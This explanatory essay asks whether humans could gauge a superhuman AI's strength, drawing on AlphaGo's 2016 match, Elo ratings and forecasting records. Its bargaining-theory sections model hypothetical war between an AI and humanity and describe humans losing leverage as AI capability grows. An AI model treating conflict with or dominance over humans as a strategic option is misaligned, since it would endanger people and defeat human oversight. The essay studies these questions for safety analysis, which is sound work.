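# Whether humans could tell how strong a superhuman AI was

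## What does it mean to see how strong an opponent is?

People who deal with an AI more capable than themselves may have to judge how strong it is before any contest with it is over. Board games are the most familiar small-scale example of this problem. A club chess player who keeps losing to a chess engine (a program that plays chess) knows that the engine is stronger, but has little idea by how much. The player can't tell whether it would also beat the world champion, or whether it would still win if it started without a knight. The player also can't explain why the engine's moves worked, and often can't say at which point the game was lost.

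Seeing how strong an opponent is involves three separate judgements: the *direction* of the difference (who is stronger), its *size* (by how much), and the *means* (how the stronger side would win). The club player has the direction right, knows almost nothing about the size, and knows less still about the means. *Legible strength* is strength that the weaker side can estimate accurately while the outcome is still open. A player who discovers the opponent's strength only at checkmate can't use that knowledge in that game. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the two sides at a particular contest. It is defined by contest because a chess engine that beats every human alive may be unable to play Go.

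Direction is the easiest of these to define. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) has the two sides play repeatedly and swap roles each time, so that any advantage of moving first cancels out. One side outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher no matter how many times they repeat the contest. Ismail guesses that twenty repetitions might be enough to tell whether a human or an AI is stronger at chess, and that backgammon would need more.

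### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Chess and Go suit the study of legible strength because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Machines overtook people first at chess, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo later became the first program to beat a top professional at Go.

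A handicap is an advantage that the weaker player receives at the start of a game. In Go it is usually two to nine extra stones, placed on the board before the first move. In chess, where players call it "odds", the stronger player starts without a pawn, a knight or something larger. The *break-even handicap* is the one at which two unequal players would score equally, and it expresses the gap between them in units that any player of the game can picture. In Go, one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone. Professionals have separate ranks, from 1 dan, the lowest, to 9 dan, and the steps between these are much smaller.

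Strong players seldom play a lost game to the end. They resign before the rules would force a result, which publicly shows that they think the position is lost. Modern Go programs estimate their own chance of winning at every move, which is a similar assessment. Chess engines traditionally score a position in pawns, though many now convert the score into chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A Go program typically learns its estimates from games against itself, so a figure of 40% is its chance of winning against a player of its own strength. Against a club player, it would almost certainly win from the same position.

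For the strength of players, as opposed to positions, the standard measure is the Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the stronger player leads by D points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76%. A 400-point lead raises it to about 91%, and an 800-point lead to about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so an expected score of 75% over four games could mean three wins and a loss, or two wins and two draws.

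A club player's expected score is close to zero against any much stronger opponent. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 should score about one point in 1,600 games against an opponent rated 2880, roughly the best rating any human has reached, and about one point in 160,000 games against an opponent rated 3680. Nobody plays enough games to tell these two opponents apart from the results.

Elo ratings are based on past results, so a new opponent has no rating until it has played. They also compare players only within a pool of people or programs who have played one another, so a rating from one chess website does not carry over to another. Ratings predict how often the stronger side will win, but they don't show how it will win. A person can know the predicted win rate exactly without understanding any of the winning plans.

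### What a wrong estimate costs

A chess player who misjudges an engine loses a game. Misjudging an opponent's strength matters more when two sides could settle a dispute instead of fighting over it, because each side decides what to accept by estimating what it would get from a fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave this argument its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why states ever go to war, given that war destroys things they could have shared under a settlement.

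In his illustration, two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, a fight is worth $30 to each of them, and both do better with any split between $31 and $69. But if each feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much.

The general condition takes a few lines. Call the whole stake 1. Suppose that an AI believes it would win with probability *p*, and that fighting would cost it *c*₁. It will accept no less than *p* − *c*₁. Humans who believe that they would win with probability *r*, at a cost of *c*₂, will accept no less than *r* − *c*₂. Both demands fit inside the stake only if

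*p* + *r* ≤ 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

A settlement that both sides find at least as good as fighting exists only if *p* and *r*, the probabilities they assign to their own victory, add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting. (At exact equality, only one division remains, and it leaves both sides indifferent.) Fearon says only that beliefs summing to more than 1 will shrink the range of possible deals and may eliminate it. The exact threshold follows in one step from the range given in *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of university lecture notes on his model. If the two sides agree about the odds, *p* and *r* sum to exactly 1, and since fighting always costs something, a deal always exists.

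Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting, so the threshold is 1.2. The AI puts its chances of winning at 0.95 and humans put theirs at 0.40, for a sum of 1.35. The AI wants at least 0.85 of the stake and humans want at least 0.30. These demands total 1.15, which is more than the whole stake, so no deal is possible. If humans instead put their chances at 0.20, they will accept 0.10. The demands then total 0.95, and any agreement that gives humans between 0.10 and 0.15 suits both sides.

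In the case that ends in a fight, the humans correctly judge that the AI is stronger, but they underestimate by how much, and that error leads to the fight. They put their own chance of winning at 0.40, while the AI puts its chance at 0.95. If these probabilities are read as expected scores, the humans see a gap of about 70 Elo points and the AI sees one of about 510.

The example also shows how far the two sides can misjudge their chances and still reach a deal. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.95, a deal is possible as long as humans put theirs no higher than 0.25. If the AI is right, that is five times their true chance of 0.05. This margin of 0.20 equals the total losses from fighting, so a less destructive war leaves less room for misjudgement. In this model, once both sides recognise that the contest is lopsided, mistakes about the size of the gap matter little because the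 Elo curve flattens. A gap of 1,200 points instead of 800 changes the chance of winning by less than one percentage point. Size matters again when the weaker side starts with a large advantage, because the size of the gap affects whether that advantage is enough.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI and expects humans to err towards overconfidence. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and may keep treating them as docile tools after they have stopped being so. Such people in effect put their chance of victory at 1. With the costs above, a deal would then be possible only if the AI put its own chance at 0.2 or lower. Goldstein also points out that nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a probability of winning a conflict, and that there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from.

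### How two sides come to disagree

One might object that two intelligent parties should not disagree so badly, because the AI's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength and humans ought to lower their estimate of their own chances accordingly. Fearon considers a strict definition of rationality, under which two parties with the same information must reach the same probabilities. Lasting disagreement then requires that one of them know something the other doesn't. Even then, they would gain by sharing what they know, unless they have reasons to misrepresent it, as rivals often do.

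Two sides can also disagree about their relative power because one is less able to work out what their shared facts imply, which Fearon classes as bounded rationality. In a contest between unequal minds, this seems more important than secrecy. In chess, for example, a club player and an engine look at the same pieces and differ only in what they can compute from them. Fearon allows that bounded rationality may matter more than secrecy in disagreements about relative power. His evidence is that he knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, of leaders reasoning that an adversary's refusal to back down meant their own side was less likely to win.

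Fearon's main historical example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Fearon gives no figure for the Russian estimate, but if "almost certainly" means 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances summed to 1.4, and a deal would have been possible only if the total costs of war exceeded two fifths of the stake. Russia refused repeated offers of compromise, and Japan won the war that followed. Part of the disagreement came from secrets. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. The Russians misjudged how Japan would fight as well as how strong it was, because they didn't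 know about the offensive strategy that this intelligence made possible.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) shows with a model that uncertainty can lead to a fight even when neither side is overconfident. In the model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to an opponent who may be strong or weak. Suppose that humans make the offer, that the AI would win with probability 0.95 if strong and 0.55 if weak, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before. A strong AI accepts nothing below 0.85, so a safe offer leaves humans with 0.15. A weak AI accepts 0.45, so offering only that much leaves humans with 0.55 if the AI is weak. If the AI is strong, it rejects the lower offer and fights, which leaves humans with an expected payoff of −0.05. The lower offer is therefore better for humans on average whenever they put the chance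 of a strong AI below two thirds. Humans who see a 60% chance that the AI is strong would still rationally risk the fight.

The remedy in this model is to narrow the range of strengths the AI might have. If humans could establish that a weak AI would win with probability 0.85 rather than 0.55, the stingy offer would be their better choice only when they put the chance of a strong AI below one third. In a related model from the lecture notes, one side does not know the other's costs. An outside observer who treats all values as equally likely would put the probability of war at 0.21. That probability rises to 0.34 when each side's estimate of its own chances is also private. These numbers depend on the uniform distributions and are not forecasts.

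*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes such bargaining failures to strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, and concludes that general progress in AI may not fix them.

### Underrating oneself

A low *r* always helps to satisfy the condition, so humans who assume the worst get peace, but the terms may be terrible for them.

Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, and humans would in fact win with probability 0.40. The AI estimates this correctly and puts its own chances at 0.60. A fight is then worth 0.30 to humans and 0.50 to the AI, and humans with accurate beliefs would end up with between 0.30 and 0.50 of the stake. But these humans believe their chance is only 0.10. They therefore think a fight is worth nothing to them, and they accept when the AI offers 0.05. That is a sixth of what a fight was actually worth to them, and the AI would have given up as much as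 ten times more to avoid one. The two sides' estimates of their own chances sum to only 0.70, far below the threshold, so no fight takes place and the humans never see a result that would show they were wrong.

Even a side that is certain to lose can bargain. Slantchev (2014) argues in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that an opponent certain to win would still suffer losses in a fight, and should be willing to give up as much as it would lose to avoid one. If those losses were worth a tenth of the stake, humans with no chance of winning could still hold out for up to that tenth. Humans who correctly judged that the AI was stronger, but considered nothing further, would give it away.

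How long this remaining leverage lasts depends on the size of the gap between humans and the AI. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power, because strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that if the losses humans can impose grow more slowly than the AI's capability, they shrink towards nothing relative to what the AI can produce. Before that point, the humans in Mohseni's model can still halt the transition to more capable AI that no longer depends on them, but whether halting helps them depends on whether they know when to do it. To know that, they have to judge the size of the gap while the AI is still changing.

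## Why did Go experts misjudge AlphaGo in 2016?

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five of their formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver (2016) described the program in *Nature* and the company announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. Lee held the top rank of 9 dan, had won 18 world titles and had been the strongest player of the previous decade.

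The win over Fan was already a surprise. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan and the match referee, Toby Manning, both admitted that they had expected Fan to win. The forecasting website Metaculus had a question on whether a program would beat a professional in 2016. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the estimate jumped from 30% to 90% on the news, and stayed below 100% only because people disagreed about whether the Fan match was official enough to count.

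Most Go players still expected Lee to win easily. But AlphaGo won every game except the fourth in their five-game match, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March (Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

### Who predicted what

Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. On 22 February he told the Associated Press that the program had looked slightly weaker than him in its October games and had not had enough time to improve, though he thought the result would be hard to predict in a year or two (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He also knew that his information was not up to date, and mentioned having heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger" (American Go E-Journal, 2016, *Man vs. Machine*). Just before the match, news outlets reported that he had learned more about how AlphaGo worked and now expected to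 win 4–1 rather than 5–0 (recounted in Conn, 2016, *The Human Dethroning Continues*).

Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, studied the October games more publicly than anyone else. American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016) reported that he was shocked at first. He thought the program played like a human professional and might beat him, but he did not think it could beat Lee. A few days later, SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016) reported his reasons, which were that AlphaGo had played "very gently. No fighting" and did not seem to understand *sente*, the initiative a player gains by making moves that the opponent has to answer. Kim thought it would need a handicap against Lee unless it improved a great deal by March.

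Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose program had solved draughts, also expected the human to win. He told Scientific American that AlphaGo was like a child prodigy with little experience. Deep Blue's line of chess programs had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. Still, Schaeffer thought AlphaGo might be able to win within a year or two.

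Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance of winning. When she first heard of the challenge, she assumed that the challenger had no idea how strong the top player was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she concluded that she had been the uninformed one. She knew Lee Sedol's strength personally, and she seems to have been the only one of these four who knew more about the program than its published games showed.

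The often-repeated claim that professionals gave Lee a 97% chance of winning goes back to a talk by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, at a scientific meeting in Washington in mid-February. GeekWire quotes him as saying that most Go players gave AlphaGo a chance of less than 5%, but "what they don't realize is how much our system has improved". The forum user pookpooi posted the 97% figure in the thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui* (2016), having copied it from the Twitter account of someone at the meeting. According to that tweet, Hassabis replied that "our internal tests are telling us something different". The two versions roughly agree, but both come from DeepMind's side and neither refers to a survey of professionals, so the number is best taken as Hassabis's impression of what they thought.

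Amateur players also favored Lee. In Uberdude's (2016) forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 votes went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo, and 10 to "too close to call". Even these totals probably overstate how many people expected AlphaGo to win, because some seem to have voted after they knew the result. After the match, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the final count for that option is twelve.

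General forecasters did better than Go players. In mid-February, bettors on BitBet favoured Lee, while forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo slightly more than an even chance. By 8 March, the day before the first game, the Good Judgment Open forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%.

The forecasts behind the average were sharply split. The comments under Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) include several by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One of them first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance, then lowered it to 5%, and counted this among the five most confident of about fifty current forecasts. Another stayed at 8%, while many ordinary users were at 60% or more. The second superforecaster conceded that the site was technically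 a game and that the 8% was partly a way of playing it, so it may not have been an honest probability.

The pessimists were also less independent than they looked, because their forecasts drew largely on one professional's reading of five games. The forecaster at 5% relied on Kim's commentary on those games for the view that AlphaGo misjudged the timing of moves. A third forecaster settled on 20% after reading a summary of the same commentary and an article by a British amateur.

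### The forecasts fitted the October program

These predictions look foolish in hindsight, but most of them were reasonable estimates of the program that had beaten Fan.

In February, pookpooi estimated AlphaGo's strength in the thread on the Fan match. Fan's Elo rating was around 3000. AlphaGo had won eight of its ten games against him, counting the informal ones, and an 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, or roughly one handicap stone. That put the October version at about 3250. Lee's rating was about 3500, so by this estimate AlphaGo was about one stone weaker than Lee.

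Under the Elo formula, a player rated 250 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 19% per game. If each game is independent, that player has about a 5% chance of winning at least three out of five. This is almost exactly the chance that professionals were giving AlphaGo, according to Hassabis, and that the most confident superforecaster gave it. These estimates would have been right if AlphaGo had not improved since October.

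The table shows what happens if the program improved in the meantime, on the same assumption that a stone is worth 250 points.

| Improvement since October | AlphaGo's chance per game | AlphaGo's chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 5% |
| One stone | 50% | 50% |
| Two stones | 81% | 95% |
| Three stones | 95% | over 99% |

An improvement of two stones was enough to take AlphaGo from having almost no chance against Lee to being the overwhelming favourite. The October games were therefore the wrong evidence for predicting the match, because even a perfect estimate of AlphaGo's strength at that time left the result almost completely open. The ratings are rough, and ten games against one opponent are limited evidence, but changing Lee's or AlphaGo's rating by 50 points would not alter this conclusion.

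After the match, DeepMind published slides reporting that the version that played in Seoul won more than half its games against the October version while giving it a handicap of three to four stones. DeepMind attributed the gain to better networks, a better search and faster hardware. It also warned that the ratings came from games between versions of AlphaGo.

The warning matters because a program can learn to beat its own predecessor in particular without becoming equally better against everyone else. Players discussed this in June 2016, when a rumour went round that AlphaGo had gained another four stones since Seoul. In the thread started by wineandgolover, in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, one suggestion was that the newest version might simply exploit a weakness it knew from the older one. (The rumour was false. A DeepMind slide soon stated that the current version was stronger,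 but "definitely not four stones".)

The match provides a weak check on the estimate of three to four stones. If AlphaGo had gained that much against humans too, it would have been 500 to 750 Elo points above Lee. Its chance of losing at least one of the five games would then have been between 6% and 24%, and it lost one. This is mild evidence that the gap between the versions was smaller against people than in self-play, or that AlphaGo had a flaw that its usual strength hid. In either case, it had improved by far more than the professionals allowed for.

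### Why they expected so little progress

Forecasters knew that AlphaGo would improve before March, but they thought five months was too short for it to improve enough to beat Lee. The superforecaster at 5% called its improvement the wildcard, and Uberdude, who predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, named it as the main uncertainty.

They based their predictions mainly on chess. The superforecaster counted nine years from a computer's first win against an International Master to the defeat of Kasparov, and Schaeffer's figure of eight years comes from the same history. But the pace of progress in chess depended on the hardware and methods of the 1980s and 1990s. AlphaGo was a different kind of program, and there was already some evidence of how quickly it was improving.

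That evidence was thin but public. According to pookpooi, Hassabis's Go teacher had put AlphaGo at about British 3 dan (an amateur rank) in February 2015, and by October it was around 9 dan on the amateur scale. Uberdude made the same comparison but put the October figure at 8 dan. So AlphaGo had gained five or six ranks in eight months. An amateur rank is worth about one stone, so the same pace for another five months would add three to four stones, the gain DeepMind later reported.

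The close agreement is partly luck. The line has only two points, one of them hearsay, and British, European and professional ranks don't fit neatly onto one scale. Uberdude expected diminishing returns, which is usually sensible for anything approaching the top of its field. But returns would have had to diminish very quickly for Lee to win. At the old pace, AlphaGo needed less than two months to gain the one stone that would make the match even. Uberdude backed Lee and pookpooi predicted 5–0 for AlphaGo, though they used nearly the same numbers.

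Longer trends in computer Go also suggested that programs would soon overtake the best humans. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past progress and estimated that this would happen in four years, only one year too early. The better-known view that it was still a decade away came from remarks by individual experts, including Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the leading programs.

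Kim had a more specific reason to expect stagnation. According to the superforecaster at 5%, he argued that a program that played mostly against itself would plateau, and that it needed games against 9-dan professionals to match them. This was a claim about how AlphaGo learned, and Kim's expertise in Go gave him no special insight into that. Later versions proved him wrong. At a Go summit in China in 2017, Okun reports, the project's lead researcher, David Silver, explained that the then-current AlphaGo had trained entirely on games played by its predecessors, because these had become the best data available.

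### What the 5–0 score left open

Several people discounted even AlphaGo's result against Fan. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Set for March 9-15* (2016), the Go author Bill Cobb called the Fan match a flawed test. He argued that one hour of thinking time per player was "lightning" Go for a professional, while the computer could use all its resources at that speed. Some forecasters on Good Judgment Open suspected that Fan had been experimenting or had not taken the games seriously.

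The informal games don't fit well with Cobb's objection. They were even faster than the formal games, yet Fan won two of them and lost all five formal games, which were played on the same days. Five games of each kind prove little, but they don't support the idea that more time would have helped him win. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Fan used all his main time in the first formal game and went well into overtime, while AlphaGo used only about 45 minutes.

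The bigger problem was that people treated the score as a measurement of AlphaGo's strength, when it only set a lower limit. A player who wins 5–0 against a 2-dan professional could be a little stronger than that professional or far stronger than anyone alive. A vastly superior program probably would not have lost two of the informal games in October, unless the short time limits hurt it, but those losses set no upper limit on AlphaGo's strength in March.

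Kim tried instead to estimate an upper limit on AlphaGo's strength from the quality of its moves. This is a good idea in principle, because a game contains more than a hundred decisions and only one result, but it works only if the observer can tell which decisions are bad.

### Calm moves and narrow wins

AlphaGo's style made its strength hard to judge. Manning noticed that it played calmly and didn't start fights by invading territory or attacking groups of stones. Kim called this style gentle and somewhat slow. To a human professional, a move that passes up points looks *soft*, meaning that a stronger player would have tried to gain more.

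The training Silver describes gives a different explanation. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate expert moves, then trained it further to win games against versions of itself. It trained a second network, the *value network*, to predict the winner from a given position. This procedure doesn't reward winning by a larger margin. Suppose one move wins by 20 points 90% of the time, and another wins by one point 95% of the time. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second move, even though its winning margin is usually 19 points smaller.

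Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, so AlphaGo's doing so should not have been entirely unfamiliar to them. The British Go Association summary describes AlphaGo as "not very aggressive as long as it's not behind". AlphaGo won its first game against Fan by only 1.5 points. That margin would look close even if AlphaGo had been in complete control, because a program that is certain of winning by 1.5 points gains nothing from a larger margin.

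Just after the match, the blogger and AI researcher Alex Irpan (2016) wrote that when a game program gives away points, either its search missed something or it found that the concession makes the win safer. If the program goes on to win, he suggested suspecting the second explanation, especially late in the game. He later limited this rule to programs that, like AlphaGo, evaluate moves by sampling possible continuations. The rule is good for reviewing a game, but it requires knowing the result, so it can't help anyone judge the program's strength beforehand.

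Commentators had the same trouble in real time during the Seoul match. A viewer recalled, in a comment on the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, that the English commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, thought Lee was ahead until near the end of the first game and was surprised when Lee resigned. Redmond was more careful in the second game, and recognised that AlphaGo was winning long before it was over. DeepMind's team did not do much better. Conn reports that Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate had been confident around the middle of the second game, when the team was not.

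The fifth game shows how misreading AlphaGo could hurt its opponent as well as mislead the audience. Fan Hui, who later wrote DeepMind's official commentary with access to AlphaGo's estimates, describes in *Game 5* how AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die at moves 58 and 59. This looked like a blunder to humans, and Lee seemed greatly relieved, but AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had barely changed. The dead stones allowed it to profit elsewhere, and ten moves later the estimate was above 70%. Fan thinks Lee's mistaken belief that he was ahead contributed to his decisive error at move 79, where he played safe when he needed to fight. The estimate reached 92% by move 144, though AlphaGo was heading for only a small winning margin.

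Some of AlphaGo's odd moves were bad, however. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered Lee's brilliant move 78 with a mistake, and its position collapsed. Fan thinks AlphaGo may also have missed a chance to decide the fifth game early.

Misunderstanding AlphaGo's style was also probably not the main reason the forecasts failed. If the Seoul version was several stones stronger than the October version, or even two, then the October version was probably weaker than Lee, as Kim thought. Some of the weaknesses he listed may have been real. He could have understood every soft move correctly and still lost his bet, because Lee played a later version. During the first game, Redmond repeatedly remarked how much more aggressive AlphaGo was than in October, but he could not tell whether it had improved or was adapting to its opponent.

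### After two games

Opinion reversed after Lee Sedol lost the first two games. Metaculus then asked a new question, *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* The 73 forecasters settled on a 25% chance, with a range from 10% to 59%. Lee won the fourth game.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written after the second game and posted while AlphaGo was winning the third, that Lee was probably far outclassed. He suggested that positions could look balanced while Lee's chances shrank steadily through small errors that no human could see. For all anyone knew, he argued, AlphaGo could have won even if Lee had taken a one-stone handicap. He compared people who thought they had spotted AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye.

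After the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that the game had at least partly invalidated his argument. AlphaGo now looked to him "superhuman with bugs", with many moves that only seemed stupid and a few that really were. He also suggested that the range in which a program is partly superhuman, yet flawed enough for a person to understand and sometimes beat, may be wider than he had assumed. Before the match, the professionals had trusted their ability to spot mistakes too much, but Yudkowsky's advice after two games to distrust it almost completely would have led people to dismiss AlphaGo's one real collapse.

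It is less clear whether the Metaculus crowd overcorrected. If Lee's chance was the same in every game, a 25% chance of winning at least one of three means about 9% per game, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 400 Elo points. With a gap of 250 points, he would have had a 19% chance per game, and the right forecast would have been 47%. One match can't distinguish between these gaps, and Lee's win does not refute a 25% forecast. Testing whether forecasters overreact to early defeats would require dozens of similar questions, to see how often the events they put at 25% happen.

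Crowd forecasts are also only a rough guide to how large a gap in strength the forecasters had in mind. The Good Judgment Open question on the whole match closed three hours before the third game, with AlphaGo at 98%. This figure is sometimes mistaken for a forecast made before the match. AlphaGo needed one more win, so 98% implies that Lee had about a 27% chance in each game, three times as much as the Metaculus answer implies. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since old forecasts can linger in an average and people avoid extreme numbers. Taken literally, though, the Good Judgment Open forecast puts the gap at about 170 points and the Metaculus forecast puts it at about 400, even though both crowds had seen the same two games.

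### The Master account

In February 2016, before the Seoul match, players on Tygem, a popular Go server, wondered whether AlphaGo was practising anonymously and looked for it among the strongest accounts. According to pookpooi, they wrongly settled on the account of Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur, because it had beaten a professional.

At the end of December 2016, an unidentified account called Magister, and later Master, began beating leading professionals on the servers Tygem and Fox. Within about a week it had won 60 fast games without a loss, including against Ke Jie, then the top-rated player in the world. The former world champion Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to anyone who could beat it. Many players guessed that it was a program, and AlphaGo was the obvious candidate, but Hassabis did not confirm until 4 January 2017 that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

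The reception was almost the reverse of the one a year earlier. People could see that Master was stronger without knowing who it was. Professionals had stopped treating unfamiliar moves as signs of weakness and soon began to copy some of them, such as very early invasions of the corner. Ke Jie wrote that after humans had spent thousands of years refining their tactics, computers were telling them they were completely wrong.

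The size of the gap was as unclear as before. Sixty straight wins supported a higher minimum estimate of AlphaGo's strength than five had, but they set no upper limit, and the games were fast, so people could easily wonder how much of the gap would remain with proper thinking time. The only direct measurement was again internal. Uberdude, in *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, mentions Huang's confirmation that the Master version had played at a three-stone handicap against the version that beat Lee. Ke Jie lost all three games of a formal match against AlphaGo in May 2017, the first by half a point, the smallest margin possible.

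### What one could have known in February 2016

In February, a careful outsider could have seen that 5% was far too low, but could not have predicted 4–1. The October version was about one stone below Lee. An outsider who didn't know whether it would gain nothing, one stone or two by March could have weighted the three equally, which gives 50% using the table above. The rate of improvement during 2015 was a reason to go higher. A reason for caution was that the gain had to come from a better program, because more computers alone would not close the gap. As a user pointed out in the thread on the Fan match, the largest configuration in DeepMind's paper rated only 28 points above the one that had beaten Fan.

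DeepMind's behaviour was also evidence of AlphaGo's strength. One user on Good Judgment Open asked why the company would schedule the match for March, rather than April or May, and offer a million-dollar prize if it thought it had only a 5% chance of winning. The user was inferring an opponent's strength from its willingness to fight, an inference that Fearon could not find leaders making in international crises. The superforecaster who had given AlphaGo a 5% chance replied that one shouldn't read too much into it. This reply had some merit, because a million dollars is little to Google, and the match would bring publicity and useful information even if AlphaGo lost. But a company that expected to lose badly would probably have waited. On this evidence, a forecaster could justify moving from 5% to about even, but hardly any further.

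Only DeepMind could play the new version of AlphaGo against the old one. It could therefore measure how much the program had improved against itself, which was the main information outsiders lacked. But DeepMind could not tell from this how much of the improvement would carry over to games against Lee, whose "tricks" AlphaGo could not train against, as Silver told Scientific American in January. The morning after the first win, Hassabis told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that DeepMind had been telling people the match was 50-50, and that this was probably still right.

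## Do the strong read the weak better than the reverse?

Both sides misjudged the gap in Seoul. The professionals expected AlphaGo to lose badly, and DeepMind, which could test its own program as often as it liked, still thought the match was even after it had won the first game. Many people believe that a stronger mind can read a weaker one but the weaker mind can't read the stronger. Those are two separate claims, and one could be true without the other. A club player may be unable to judge a grandmaster, and the grandmaster may still be bad at guessing what the club player will do next.

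### Judging a move and finding it

Judging a chess move takes much the same work as finding a good one, because the player has to work out where the move and its alternatives lead. The psychology paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes this argument about skills in general. Its example is grammar, where writing a correct sentence and recognising one take the same knowledge. People who lack that knowledge should therefore misjudge other people's sentences as well as their own.

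Suppose a chess player reliably sees four moves ahead. She will notice any mistake that can be punished within four moves. An opponent who sees six moves ahead doesn't make such mistakes, and neither does one who sees twelve, so she can't judge how much stronger either one is by looking for errors. Some of their moves will even look like errors to her, because they give something up immediately and win it back more than four moves later. This may partly explain Myungwan Kim's complaint that AlphaGo played too gently.

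Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the general rule in his 2008 essay *The Level Above Mine*, writing that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". His example was someone who earnestly told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. His wild guess was that people more than about one standard deviation above an observer might start to become hard to tell apart. The essay also contains evidence against a very strict version of the rule, because two of his friends could apparently rank people they looked up to. One was in awe of the physicist E. T. Jaynes but did not get the same impression from Yudkowsky, and the other named the mathematician John Conway as someone who seemed substantially more intelligent than Yudkowsky.

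Chess ratings give a rough idea of what one standard deviation means. On Lichess, a chess site, the mean rating is 1525, about 5% of players are below 1000 and about 10% are above 2000. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 350 points. If they also work like Elo ratings, an average player should score about 12 points in 100 games against an opponent one standard deviation higher, and about 2 points against an opponent two standard deviations higher. Results can still distinguish those two opponents, but at three standard deviations the expected score drops to about a quarter of a point in 100 games, and results are no longer much use. So if people can't tell levels apart beyond one standard deviation, it must be because they can't interpret the moves, since scores are still informative at two.

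Judging and doing also overlap less in some fields than in others. Kruger and Dunning point out that basketball coaches can judge a dunk that they could never perform, because the hard part is physical. They also doubt that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game, and people don't overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because they have no idea how to begin. People can be confidently wrong only if they know enough to produce an answer that feels right. In a contest with an AI, people would therefore be most likely to overrate themselves in fields they already practise, such as diplomacy or military planning.

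### Grading better answers

Kruger and Dunning tested whether weak performers can recognise stronger ones. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. The bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but estimated their performance at the 61st. Several weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter returned, and each graded five classmates' tests. The researchers chose these tests to match the average and spread of the whole class's scores, and told the students so.

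The grades the top students gave correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students misjudged each test by about 1.8 questions out of 20, and the bottom students by about 3.5. Everyone then looked at their own test again and could revise their self-ratings. The top students, who had put themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th, raised their estimates. The bottom students did not lower theirs, and the slight rise in their estimates was not statistically significant.

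This experiment fits the claim about judging people stronger than oneself quite well. A correlation of 0.37 means that the weak graders had some sense of who was better. But the groups were small, and because everyone graded a mixture of tests, the correlations don't isolate how well a weak student judges a much stronger one. Grading a multiple-choice grammar test is also almost the same as taking it, so judging and doing overlap about as much as they can.

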